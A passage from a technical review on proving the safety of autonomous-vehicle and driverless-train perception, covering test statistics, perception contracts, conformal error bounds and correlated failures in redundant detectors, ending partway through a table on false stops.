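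Repeating the calculation with one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical rule. Under the least favourable prior, a system that meets the goal now has a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, so a death is almost impossible unless the system misses the goal. For this reason, Popov's workshop talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the method too brittle for practical use. The criticism seems fair for large fleets, which will have some accidents. The method is more useful for planning a test than for judging a long record.

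### Correlated frames

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the frames of a video are not independent. In 555 videos analysed in *Pack and Detect* (2018), the areas containing objects overlapped by 94.4% on average from one frame to the next. A second image of the same car taken a tenth of a second later adds little information.

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give the same precision. If *N* frames come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group, it is

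*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

A thousand approaches of 150 frames each contain 150,000 frames. If the correlation between frames in the same approach is 0.2, these are equivalent to about 4,900 independent frames, and if it is 1, to 1,000.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detection, acknowledges that its frame-by-frame evaluation overstates the evidence. Some of its results for rain come from only 24 recorded scenes, and scenes from the same drive may not be independent. Even if a detector made no mistake in 24 independent scenes, the true share of scenes with a mistake could be as high as 12%. The remedy is to count whole approaches or whole drives as trials, and to collect more separate drives instead of longer ones.

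A long test can become less convincing if the assessor doubts that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to an assessor who suspects that failures come in groups. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 trials, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As failure-free trials accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls. If trials were independent, even a system that met the goal exactly would probably have failed within a million of them. After a million trials without a failure, the assessor therefore begins to suspect that the trials were all alike, perhaps because they were too easy, or that nobody noticed the failures.

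A few isolated failures can resolve this doubt, because they show that the test can reveal failures and that one failure does not lead to another. Engineers can get some of the same reassurance by adding approaches on which they know the detector fails and checking that the test reports those failures.

### Tests that do not match use

Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect balanced data, with similar numbers of each class, so the component learns them all. These data do not follow the operational profile, so engineers have to reweight the results by condition, as in ISCaP.

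Popov's talk gives an example in which the mixture of conditions raises the overall estimated accident rate even though no accidents occur. A fleet drives 500 miles in five conditions without an accident, so the estimated rate falls in every condition. But the most dangerous condition is more common than expected, and its estimated share of driving rises from 10% to 23%. With Popov's figures, the overall estimate rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 accidents per mile. In a model with a single rate for all conditions, the estimate would have fallen.

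Rare conditions raise the question of whether to test them more than their share. Popov doubts the common assumption that tests on difficult scenarios are enough to show that a vehicle is safe. A simple case supports the doubt. Suppose heavy rain occurs in 1% of approaches, and the detector completes 30 million test approaches without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is then:

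| Share of tests in heavy rain | No assumption about the two conditions | Detector fails at most a tenth as often in clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in use | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without an assumption about how the detector's reliability differs between rain and clear weather, testing more in the rain makes the bound worse, because it leaves fewer tests for the clear weather in which the vehicle does nearly all its driving. If engineers can show that the detector is at least ten times more reliable in clear weather, the same tests make the bound five times better. Concentrating on difficult conditions therefore helps only when there is separate evidence that the others are easier. Engineers could plausibly find such evidence for rain, but are less likely to for conditions like crowding, where the lidar detector's measured miss rate was slightly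 lower than in nominal scenes.

### Wrong labels

A test also depends on the labels that define an error. In the 2026 lidar study, detecting a real object counts as an error if the annotators did not mark it, which makes the detector look worse than it is. It is more dangerous when the annotators and the detector both overlook a car, because the test then records no error.

Suppose annotators overlook one stopped car in 1,000, and the detector misses the same cars because both struggle with dark cars in shadow. The detector can then get a perfect test result while having a failure rate of 10⁻³, however many approaches the test contains. Reviewing only the frames in which the detector disagrees with the labels will never reveal these cars. Engineers need to relabel a random sample that includes apparent successes, preferably using another sensor. They can also label each recording backwards,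 since a parked car that is obvious from 10 metres away was also there when the sensor was 100 metres away.

### Simulated evidence

Simulators can run millions of approaches with few resources and allow methods, such as multilevel splitting, that engineers cannot apply on a real road. These methods reduce the random error of the estimate, but not any error that comes from the simulator. Dong and colleagues set three conditions for using simulation: engineers must be able to justify its realism, it must cover enough scenarios, and engineers must check it against some real tests.

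According to Popov, the most serious problem is accidents that a simulator fails to reproduce, since missing them makes the vehicle look safer than it is. Engineers can partly measure this by recreating approaches in which the detector failed on the road. If they recreate 20 and the simulated detector fails in all of them, then, with 95% confidence, the simulator reproduces at least 86% of such failures. A test of 30 million failure-free simulated approaches would then support a bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁷, with a combined confidence of at least 90%.

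This correction is small, but it covers only failures like the 20 in the sample. A simulator that does not model droplets on the windscreen will never produce a failure caused by them, and its results will not reveal the omission. Real tests have to bound the rate of such failures, and the zero-failure rule applies to those tests in full. Simulation can therefore replace real tests for well-understood causes, but unmodelled causes still require high road mileage.

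Zhao and colleagues offer one way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Simulation supports the prior confidence *θ*, and road miles are used to update it. It is hard to decide how much confidence a given amount of simulation justifies. Popov argues for combining evidence from roads, proving grounds and simulators, which would also reduce the risk of overlooking important difficult scenarios, but says he knows of no work that attempts this.

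### New software and new places

Retraining changes the detector, so evidence about the old version no longer applies directly. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempt to repair a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the system. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues consider safety arguments based on miles driven impractical for vehicles that are updated frequently.

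Zhao and colleagues calculate how much old evidence is worth when engineers are fairly sure that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million miles that support the claim about deaths at 90% prior confidence. The new version needs no further miles if engineers are certain it is no worse, another 19 million if they are 99% sure, and 170 million if they are 80% sure. The same figures apply to an unchanged vehicle that moves to a new city. Because a small doubt adds so many miles, the evidence for "no worse" deserves as much scrutiny as the original tests.

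For a detector, that evidence can come from running both versions on the same recordings and examining every approach that the new version fails and the old one passed. But a team that retrains whenever the detector fails gradually fits it to those recordings, so passing them becomes weaker evidence. Even with fresh recordings for each version, repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass. If 14 successive versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, and each gets a new test at 95% confidence, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. A team can guard against both problems by keeping some recordings sealed until the final version and by requiring higher confidence for each new attempt.

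For a new area, Popov proposes keeping the accident rates for each condition and replacing only the operational profile. A manufacturer could then predict the overall rate from local weather and traffic before driving there. This works only if the accident rate in each condition is the same in both places. A detector may miss far more cars in the spray and reflections of a flooded street than on a well-drained motorway, even if both are labelled "heavy rain" and receive the same millimetres per hour.

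## Proving safety when perception error is bounded

Testing alone rarely shows that dangerous errors are rare enough, but some errors are harmless however often they occur. A car can stay in its lane even if its software misjudges its position by a few centimetres in every frame. If engineers can bound the size of such errors, they may be able to prove that no sequence of errors within the bound causes a hazard. They then don't need to count hazardous error patterns or assume that errors are independent. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit.

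### Perception contracts

A perception contract states such a bound formally. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function *M* that assigns to each true state *x* of the vehicle a set *M*(*x*) of possible outputs. For a safe region *R* and a stated set of environments *E*, the contract must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state in *R* and every environment in *E*, the component's real output lies in *M*(*x*).
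- **Correctness:** if the vehicle is in *R* and the controller receives any output in *M*(*x*), the vehicle is still in *R* one step later.

If correctness and conformance both hold, a vehicle that starts in *R* never leaves it in those environments. Engineers can prove correctness because it depends only on the controller and the vehicle's motion, which they can describe with equations. Conformance depends on a neural network and its images, so they have to test it. The contract gives them a specification for the component that they can check one output at a time. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues built early versions of such contracts from safety requirements, data and an analysis of the software that uses the component's output.

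### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide, so its centre can be up to 0.85 metres from the centre of the lane. Every half second, the controller moves the car back towards the centre by a fifth of its estimated offset. Wind and the slope of the road push it up to 0.05 metres either way. If *d* is the true offset, *y* the estimate and *w* the push, the next offset is

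*d* − 0.2*y* + *w*.

The figures are illustrative, and the model leaves out the car's heading.

The car stays in its lane if *d* − 0.2*y* is between −0.80 and 0.80. For a car to the right of the centre, the main danger is an estimate that is too low:

| True offset (m) | Lowest safe estimate (m) | Largest safe underestimate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | −1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | −0.50 | 1.20 |
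| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

An error of 1.5 metres is safe at the centre of the lane, but an error of 0.7 metres is unsafe at the edge. A single limit of 0.60 metres is safe everywhere but stricter than necessary near the centre.

The limit also determines the ODD. If the largest error is 0.25 metres in clear daylight, 0.45 in light rain and 0.90 in low sun, the contract holds in daylight and light rain, and the engineers have to exclude low sun.

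Contracts work less well for the stopped car in the running example. When perception misses the car, the planning software receives data showing an empty road, not a slightly wrong distance. A contract sets the same limits at every step regardless of what came before, so one that permitted a miss in one frame would permit a miss in every frame, and the proof would fail. Counting misses over an approach works better for that hazard.

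### Searching for a contract and its environments

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called DaRePC. DaRePC starts with a wide range of environments and fits a contract to sampled outputs of the perception component. For each state, the contract has a central value and a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the samples. The algorithm then calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could reach under any outputs the contract allows.

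If the reachable set stays within the safety requirement, the search ends. If part of the set falls outside it, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller groups, removes the environments with the largest errors and fits a tighter contract. If the whole set falls outside it at some moment, the algorithm reports those starting states and environments as a counterexample.

Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the runway. They varied the ambient brightness and the sun angle. After 12 rounds, DaRePC had found an irregularly shaped set of environments. At certain sun angles it kept dim conditions, because the sun lit the runway, but excluded nearly normal light, because glare hid the runway's features. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle could not have described this set.

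In simulation, all 30 landings inside the region met the requirement, while 8 of the 10 outside it did not. For a drone flying through gates in varying fog and light, all 20 flights inside the region succeeded, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed. The search therefore found a useful boundary in both cases.

The evidence for conformance is much weaker than the word "proof" suggests. To limit sampling error to *ε* with a chance of failure *δ*, the algorithm needs

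*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

samples. For the landing system, Li and colleagues chose *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 0.1%, which gives about 34,500 samples, but the target was only 90% conformance. For the drone it was 70%. In the 30 landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs were within the contract, which leaves roughly 14 outside it per landing. The proof does not cover what happens after such an output. The case for safety then depends on the simulations, and 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

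*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the search from staying within limits to returning to a planned path. The method uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of deviation that must shrink over time for every output the contract allows. Li, Ji and colleagues applied the method to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. The method also learns conformance from samples, so it has the same gap.

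### Correcting perception during a drive

A contract lists the possible outputs for a known state, but during a drive the software has only the output. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore proposed inferring the possible error from the perceived value. Miao and colleagues use the same idea to correct perception as the vehicle drives. Their software finds all the true states that could have produced an output and gives the controller the riskiest one. With the lane-keeping error limit of 0.60 metres, an estimate of 0.2 metres could come from any offset between −0.4 and 0.8 metres, so the controller would steer as if the offset were 0.8 metres.

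They simulated a car that follows another and keeps to its lane, on three road shapes, in six weather conditions and with three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 combinations with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used real camera software. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%) and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average.

The benefit depended heavily on the controller. With the same perception software, the correction made all 15 unsafe cases safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states outside the calculated set. They had trained a neural network to produce these sets, which contained the true state in 91.2% of test data.

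Their proof also requires that any action that is safe in the riskiest state be safe in less risky ones. Braking for the nearest possible position of the car ahead meets this condition. Steering may not, because if the controlled car could be near either edge of the lane, steering away from one edge moves it towards the other.

### Error bounds for each region

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) allow a stated chance *α* that the error bound fails, rather than assuming that it always holds. To set the bound by conformal prediction, engineers take the largest error in each of *N* recorded drives and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 999 drives and *α* = 5%, it is the 950th smallest error.

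A new drive stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − *α* if it is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the drives is equally likely. Errors within a drive may be correlated in any way, because each drive counts as one data point.

A single bound would be too large for most of the road if perception is poor only in a few places. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the vehicle's possible states into regions and proceed as follows:

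1. For each region, they take the largest error that each drive had there and calculate a bound with its own chance of failure, *αᵢ*. The *αᵢ* add up to *α*.
2. They calculate the reachable set, using each region's bound while the vehicle is in that region.
3. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, the vehicle stays safe for the whole drive with a probability of at least 1 − *α*.

In the lane-keeping example, suppose the error bound is 0.3 metres on straight road and 0.7 metres in a bend that takes five steps. If engineers apply the 0.7-metre bound everywhere, the reachable offset grows towards 0.95 metres, and they can't prove that the car stays in its lane. If they use a separate bound for each region, a car that starts within 0.55 metres of the centre stays within that distance on the straight and reaches at most 0.82 metres in the bend. If the two chances of failure add up to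 5%, the car stays in its lane throughout the drive with a probability of at least 95%.

Geng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles. One was a car climbing a hill, with blurred images, and the other was a tenth-scale racing car turning a corner with lidar. They compared their best regional result with the best result from bounds that vary by time step:

| | Hill car, by region | Hill car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
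|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test drives within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Hours of computation | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |

The reachable sets shrank by 21% for the hill car but by only 0.5% for the racing car. The advantage also depends on using enough regions. With two or three, the hill car's reachable sets were larger than with the best time-based bounds. The racing car's result covers 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, and took about nine days to compute. Much of that time was spent following many possible futures separately. Merging similar futures more aggressively cut the computation to 74 hours and reduced the car's proven distance from the wall only from 21 to 20 centimetres.

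### Markov models from confusion rates

When a perception component outputs categories, such as "left of centre", engineers can measure how often it confuses them and record the rates in a table called a confusion matrix. A Markov model combines these rates with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes how Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) replaced a vision system with a model based on its confusion matrix. They could then analyse perception, controller and vehicle together.

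Suppose a car in the centre of its lane drifts to the edge in 2% of steps. At the edge, the camera software reports this correctly 95% of the time, and the car steers back to the centre. The other 5% of the time, it reports "centre" and the car carries on, leaving the lane in 40% of those cases and staying at the edge in the rest. These probabilities give the car a 67% chance of staying in the lane for 1,000 steps.

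That figure is based on the 5% being exact. If the 5% came from 5 errors in 100 test images, the 95% interval for the true confusion rate is 1.6% to 11.3%, and the chance of staying in the lane could be from 39% to 88%. Interval models account for this sampling error by using the whole interval in the calculation instead of a single estimate.

Scarbro and Mangal use an interval model in a shield, software that blocks risky actions during operation. The shield tracks the probability of each true state given the observations so far, for every confusion rate within the intervals. It permits an action only if its worst-case probability of being safe is at least *β*.

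On TaxiNet, a model of an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line, this shield failed in 25.5% of 20-step runs at the setting where it failed least, and blocked every action in another 21.5%. A shield that used single estimates failed in 35.5% and blocked every action in 15.5%. The interval method is safer here, but neither result would be acceptable for a real aircraft. The interval method was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344.

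### Why a guarantee for each step decays

If a vehicle stays safe with a probability of at least 0.999 at each step, whatever happened before, its probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. At that rate, a 99% guarantee for an hour would require a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step, and the running example's tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would require at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per step.

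Scarbro and Mangal guarantee that a vehicle stays safe for *H* steps with a probability of at least (*βγ*)*ᴴ*, where *β* is the minimum probability that a permitted action is safe and *γ* is the minimum probability that a safe action keeps the vehicle safe. The guarantee holds if the intervals contain the true confusion rates, which they do with a stated confidence. On TaxiNet, with *β* = 0.95, *γ* = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is 36%. In simulation, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% to 73% of runs. The guarantee is lower because it assumes the minimum permitted probability at every step.

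A perception contract avoids this decay if every output conforms, because the vehicle then remains in the safe region after each step. The contract loses this advantage if only 90% of outputs conform. If outputs conformed independently, only 35% of ten-step sequences would stay within the contract throughout.

A conformal bound covers a whole drive, so its guarantee does not weaken during the drive, but it applies only to drives of the calibrated length. At 95% per five-second run, the guaranteed chance of completing 14 independent runs safely is below half. Guaranteeing a higher probability requires more data. For the running example's limit of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per approach, the conformal formula gives no finite bound until engineers have recorded about 25 million approaches. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't avoid the large test samples that direct testing requires.

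### Assumptions behind the proofs

Conformal bounds lose their guarantee when new drives differ from the recorded ones. Even a new controller can cause this by taking the vehicle into different positions. Confusion rates are less sensitive to the controller because engineers measure them separately for each true state. But they change if the images of a given state change, for example because of a new camera or wetter weather.

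The proofs also depend on a correct model of the vehicle's motion. In the lane-keeping example, doubling the sideways push from 0.05 to 0.10 metres per step lowers the permitted perception error from 0.60 to 0.35 metres. Light rain, where the error is 0.45 metres, would then be outside the contract even though the camera software had not changed. The racing-car proof assumes that the tyres never slip. This is least plausible in fast corners, where most of the car's perception errors also occurred.

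Assumptions about sensing are often harder to find. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. They extracted 423 assumptions and gave each at least one label. Labels for sensing and perception made up 8.5% of the total, compared with 53.8% for modelling. Perception assumptions were also less prominent in support of safety guarantees than in support of performance or feasibility guarantees.

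The low share does not by itself show that authors omitted something. A paper about a controller with accurate sensors may need few perception assumptions, and the review notes that some papers include perception within a broader model. Still, the finding is a good reason to ask what a proof assumes about the camera. One paper in the review states its assumption precisely by limiting how many measurements may be missing in any window of a given length. For a lane camera, the equivalent might be at most two missing estimates in any ten consecutive frames, a limit engineers can test and write into the ODC.

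## Redundant channels and the independence assumption

When one detector misses too many objects, designers can add others and let the vehicle proceed only if all of them report a clear path. If each detector misses 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, two together miss 0.16% and six together miss about four in a billion. Multiplying the miss rates is invalid if the detectors tend to miss the same obstacles. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, used this calculation to argue that cameras alone could make driverless freight trains safe enough.

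### The freight-train design

The trains have no staff on board and run at up to 120 km/h on open lines, where cars, people or fallen trees may be on the track. The hazard is that the detection system reports "no obstacle" when one is present. Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to safety integrity level 3. They take this rate from an earlier risk analysis, arguing that a collision endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train. This argument is weaker for people in a car on a level crossing, who are in as much danger from either kind of train. A later research project, ATO-RISK, also named level 3 as the strictest level needed.

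The system has three modules, each with two channels. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter in each module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and raises an error flag if the two disagree for long. Another voter compares the modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. Rail engineers call these arrangements 2-out-of-2 and 3-out-of-3, because the train needs that many matching reports to continue. Unless a voter fails, the train continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

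Gleirscher and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it, to find out how a module could fail. In one branch, the channels disagree and the voter mishandles this. In another, both channels fail at once because of their sensors or perception software. The analysis assumes that a strict development process has removed design faults from the hardware and conventional code, leaving only random hardware faults and obstacles that a channel does not recognise.

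### The coupon-collector test

A channel may fail to recognise a whole type of obstacle. To look for such gaps, Gleirscher and colleagues adapt the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get at least one coupon of every type. If type *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of draws is

E(*X*) = ∫ (1 − ∏(1 − e^(−*pᵢx*))) d*x*, for *x* from 0 to infinity.

With ten equally common types, this is about 29.

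The coupons here are images of obstacles, and the types are classes of image that a channel handles alike. For the neural network, two images are in the same class if one can be gradually transformed into the other without changing the network's output. For the conventional software, they are in the same class if they follow the same path through the program. Testers draw labelled images from a large database until they have covered every known class. They then suppose that there is one more class, of obstacles that the channel reports as "no obstacle", and calculate how many more images would probably reveal it. If those images don't reveal it, they conclude that the set of known classes is complete.

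By the zero-failure rule, the test still requires about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of drawing a hidden class that makes up 0.1% of obstacles. It also cannot reveal a type of obstacle missing from the database. The channels in the study's example, which miss 4% of obstacles, would very probably show a miss within the first 74 images. The test can therefore find gaps in a channel's training, but it cannot justify the low hazard rate of the whole system.

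### From a channel to an hourly rate

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate a module's failure probability with a Markov model. Its states record each channel's stage in a cycle of sensing, perceiving, communicating and voting, and whether its data indicate no obstacle, an obstacle or a degraded image. At each step, a channel either works or fails with a stated probability. Software then adds up the probabilities of every path that ends in an undetected failure. The miss rates remain variables, so engineers can insert measured values later.

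Sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result, which is close to the product of the two miss rates. The study judges from published reports that neither channel would currently miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and uses 4% as its example. It also assumes that a train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour:

| | Probability of a miss | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|
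| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (0.04²) | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules (0.0016³) | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result for three modules is about 290 times better than the target. The paper's single-module rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour does not follow from its inputs, but the error does not affect the final figure.

The 4% is less reliable than its use in the calculation implies, because it comes from reports on image classification, whereas the train needs to detect an obstacle early enough to stop. At 120 km/h and a braking rate of 0.6 m/s², stopping takes about 930 metres. A channel that misses 4% of obstacles in ordinary photographs could miss far more at that distance.

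### When the modules share failures

Reliability engineers call the share of failures that redundant parts have in common the beta factor. If all three modules share a fraction *β* of their failures, the hazard rate is approximately

(2/24) × (0.0016*β* + 0.0016³).

| Share of module failures common to all three | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
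| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the modules share 1% of their failures, the rate is 13 times the target. To meet the target, they can share at most about one failure in 1,300. Adding an independent third module would not be enough if the other two always failed together, because the rate would be 0.0016² × 2/24, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Such a small beta factor would be unusual. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) estimated beta factors of 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software in a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. Those values come from a scoring table and apply to identical processors, so differently trained detectors should have a lower beta factor, but it would have to be less than 1/160 of even the hardware value. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European rail standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random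 hardware faults, so they propose to certify the system under ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products.

### Fog and other common causes

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) includes two standard models of common-cause failure. In a lethal-shock model, one event disables every component, as in the calculation with *β*. In a binomial failure rate model, the event gives each component the same raised chance of failing, and the components then fail independently. The binomial model suits mist, which makes every camera less reliable without blinding any of them.

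Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in mist that raises each channel's miss rate from 4% to 50%. The average miss rate rises only from 4% to 4.5%. But the probability that all six channels miss an obstacle in mist is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so the hazard rate is at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 130 times the target. The channels' misses are independent within each condition, but they are correlated across all obstacles because mist raises every channel's miss rate at once.

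Gleirscher and colleagues recognise fog, snow and sandstorms as common causes, but leave them out of the independence calculation because they expect at least one channel to detect the problem and stop the train. A channel would detect fog when successive images are identical and show no discernible shapes. This test works when fog hides everything. But if visibility is 1 km, the track 20 metres ahead keeps 94% of its contrast under Koschmieder's model, while an obstacle 900 metres ahead keeps only 7%. The test would miss this fog because the camera still delivers sharp, changing images of the nearby track.

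Temperature, as well as weather, can be a common cause of sensor faults. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) review faults in cameras, lidar and radar, and cite separate studies in which temperature shifted the calibration of lidar and of radar. They found that earlier work had paid little attention to combined faults. Their software can inject 94 kinds of fault into recorded data. Engineers could use it to simulate the effects of one cause on several sensors and count the joint misses, though the count would be only as realistic as the injected faults.

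Channels can also share a weakness when all the equipment is working normally. If no training set contains a fallen power cable, every network may fail to detect one. A dark rock in a shadowed cutting may be hard for any camera-based method to detect.

### Pixel explanations and joint errors

Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test whether two channels "evaluate images 'in a similar way'". For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then compares the two sets of pixels, checking whether they vary together more than chance would explain. If the sets are dependent, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If they are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent too.

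That conclusion does not follow, because channels that rely on different pixels can still fail together. One might recognise a fallen tree by the texture of its bark and the other by its outline, and dusk could hide both. The test could also reject a good pair of channels. Two detectors that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the tree, wherever it lies in the image, so their explanations will be related even if their rare misses are not. Similar explanations may suggest where to look for a shared weakness, but they are poor evidence of how often it causes joint errors.

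Joint errors are easy to count for two channels. If each channel independently misses 4% of obstacles, both should miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacle images. A count of 100 would show that the misses are not independent.

### Measured correlations

Researchers have made such counts for other detectors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation *ρ* between the errors of two networks, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. When both networks have a small error rate *p*, they fail together with probability

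*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) ≈ *p*² + *ρp*.

Since *p* is much larger than *p*², even a weak correlation can dominate the result.

On handwritten letters, the errors of two networks with the same training data had a correlation of 0.71. Giving the networks different architectures made almost no difference, while separate training data lowered the correlation to about 0.58. Five networks each misread about 9% of letters, and all five misread the same letter about 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen about six times in a million. Training networks to make different errors reduced the correlation further, but strong pressure to differ made them much less accurate.

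In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. If the two channels in a freight-train module had that correlation, the module would miss 1.1% of obstacles instead of 0.16%. The networks were small and the images simple, so the figures do not carry over to trains, but they are good evidence that separate training does not guarantee independence.

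More recent work on driving also found more shared errors than independence would predict. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) combined up to five detectors on simulated street scenes. With one detector, 19.4% of results were errors, counting both missed and false objects. The share of errors common to every detector was 9.6% with two detectors, 6.8% with three and 4.4% with five. Five independent detectors, each as unreliable as the first, would have shared roughly 0.03%. Two versions of YOLO, a family of similar networks, shared 15.6% of errors, while FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, shared 7.1%. This conflicts with the finding on handwritten letters that architecture hardly matters, perhaps because the networks in that study differed by only one layer.

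Different sensors also miss many of the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, recorded which of 187,544 objects in real traffic a camera detector and a lidar detector found. Their counts give the following rates:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
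| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% | 0.49 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

The miss rates are high partly because a detection counts only if it overlaps the object's true position well enough. The correlation is weakest for nearby objects, so part of the overall correlation comes from distance, which makes objects harder for both sensors to detect. Engineers can remove that part by calculating the joint miss rate separately for each range of distances, as ISCaP does for crowding. Some dependence would remain, since even within 10 metres the two detectors missed the same object nearly twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. Cao and colleagues did not separate the results by weather or include radar, so the table doesn't show whether radar would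 compensate for fog.

### Testing whether failures are shared

To show with 95% confidence that the three freight-train modules share fewer than 0.075% of their failures, testers would need about 4,000 failures of one module, none of them shared by the other two. A module fails on one obstacle in 625, so collecting 4,000 failures takes 2.5 million obstacles. Testing the complete system directly takes the same number of obstacles, because the target is at most one miss in about 830,000. At two obstacles a day, a single train would need about 3,400 years. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise found that, for pairs of networks in general, proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as redundancy was supposed to save.

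Adding a different kind of sensor can help, as Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest. If the camera modules share 1% of their failures, the hazard rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A radar would bring this rate below the target if it detected at least 92.5% of the obstacles that all the cameras miss. Its detection rate for obstacles in general would not establish this, because obstacles the cameras miss may also be harder for radar to detect.

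About 40 obstacles that every camera missed and the radar detected would support this claim. Finding 40 in normal service would again take 2.5 million encounters, but engineers can stage such cases on a test track with fog, darkness and dark objects. The evidence is valid only if the staged obstacles resemble those that the cameras miss in service. However, it does address the right question, which is whether the radar detects obstacles when the cameras fail. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers instead of the number of sensors.

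### The cost in false stops

Every additional module can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a train passes ten things an hour that could be mistaken for an obstacle, such as shadows or plastic bags, and each module is fooled by each of them with probability 0.2%. If all errors are independent, the voting rule has these effects:

| Modules that must report an obstacle to stop the train | Missed obstacles per hour | False stops |
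|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One in 17 hours |
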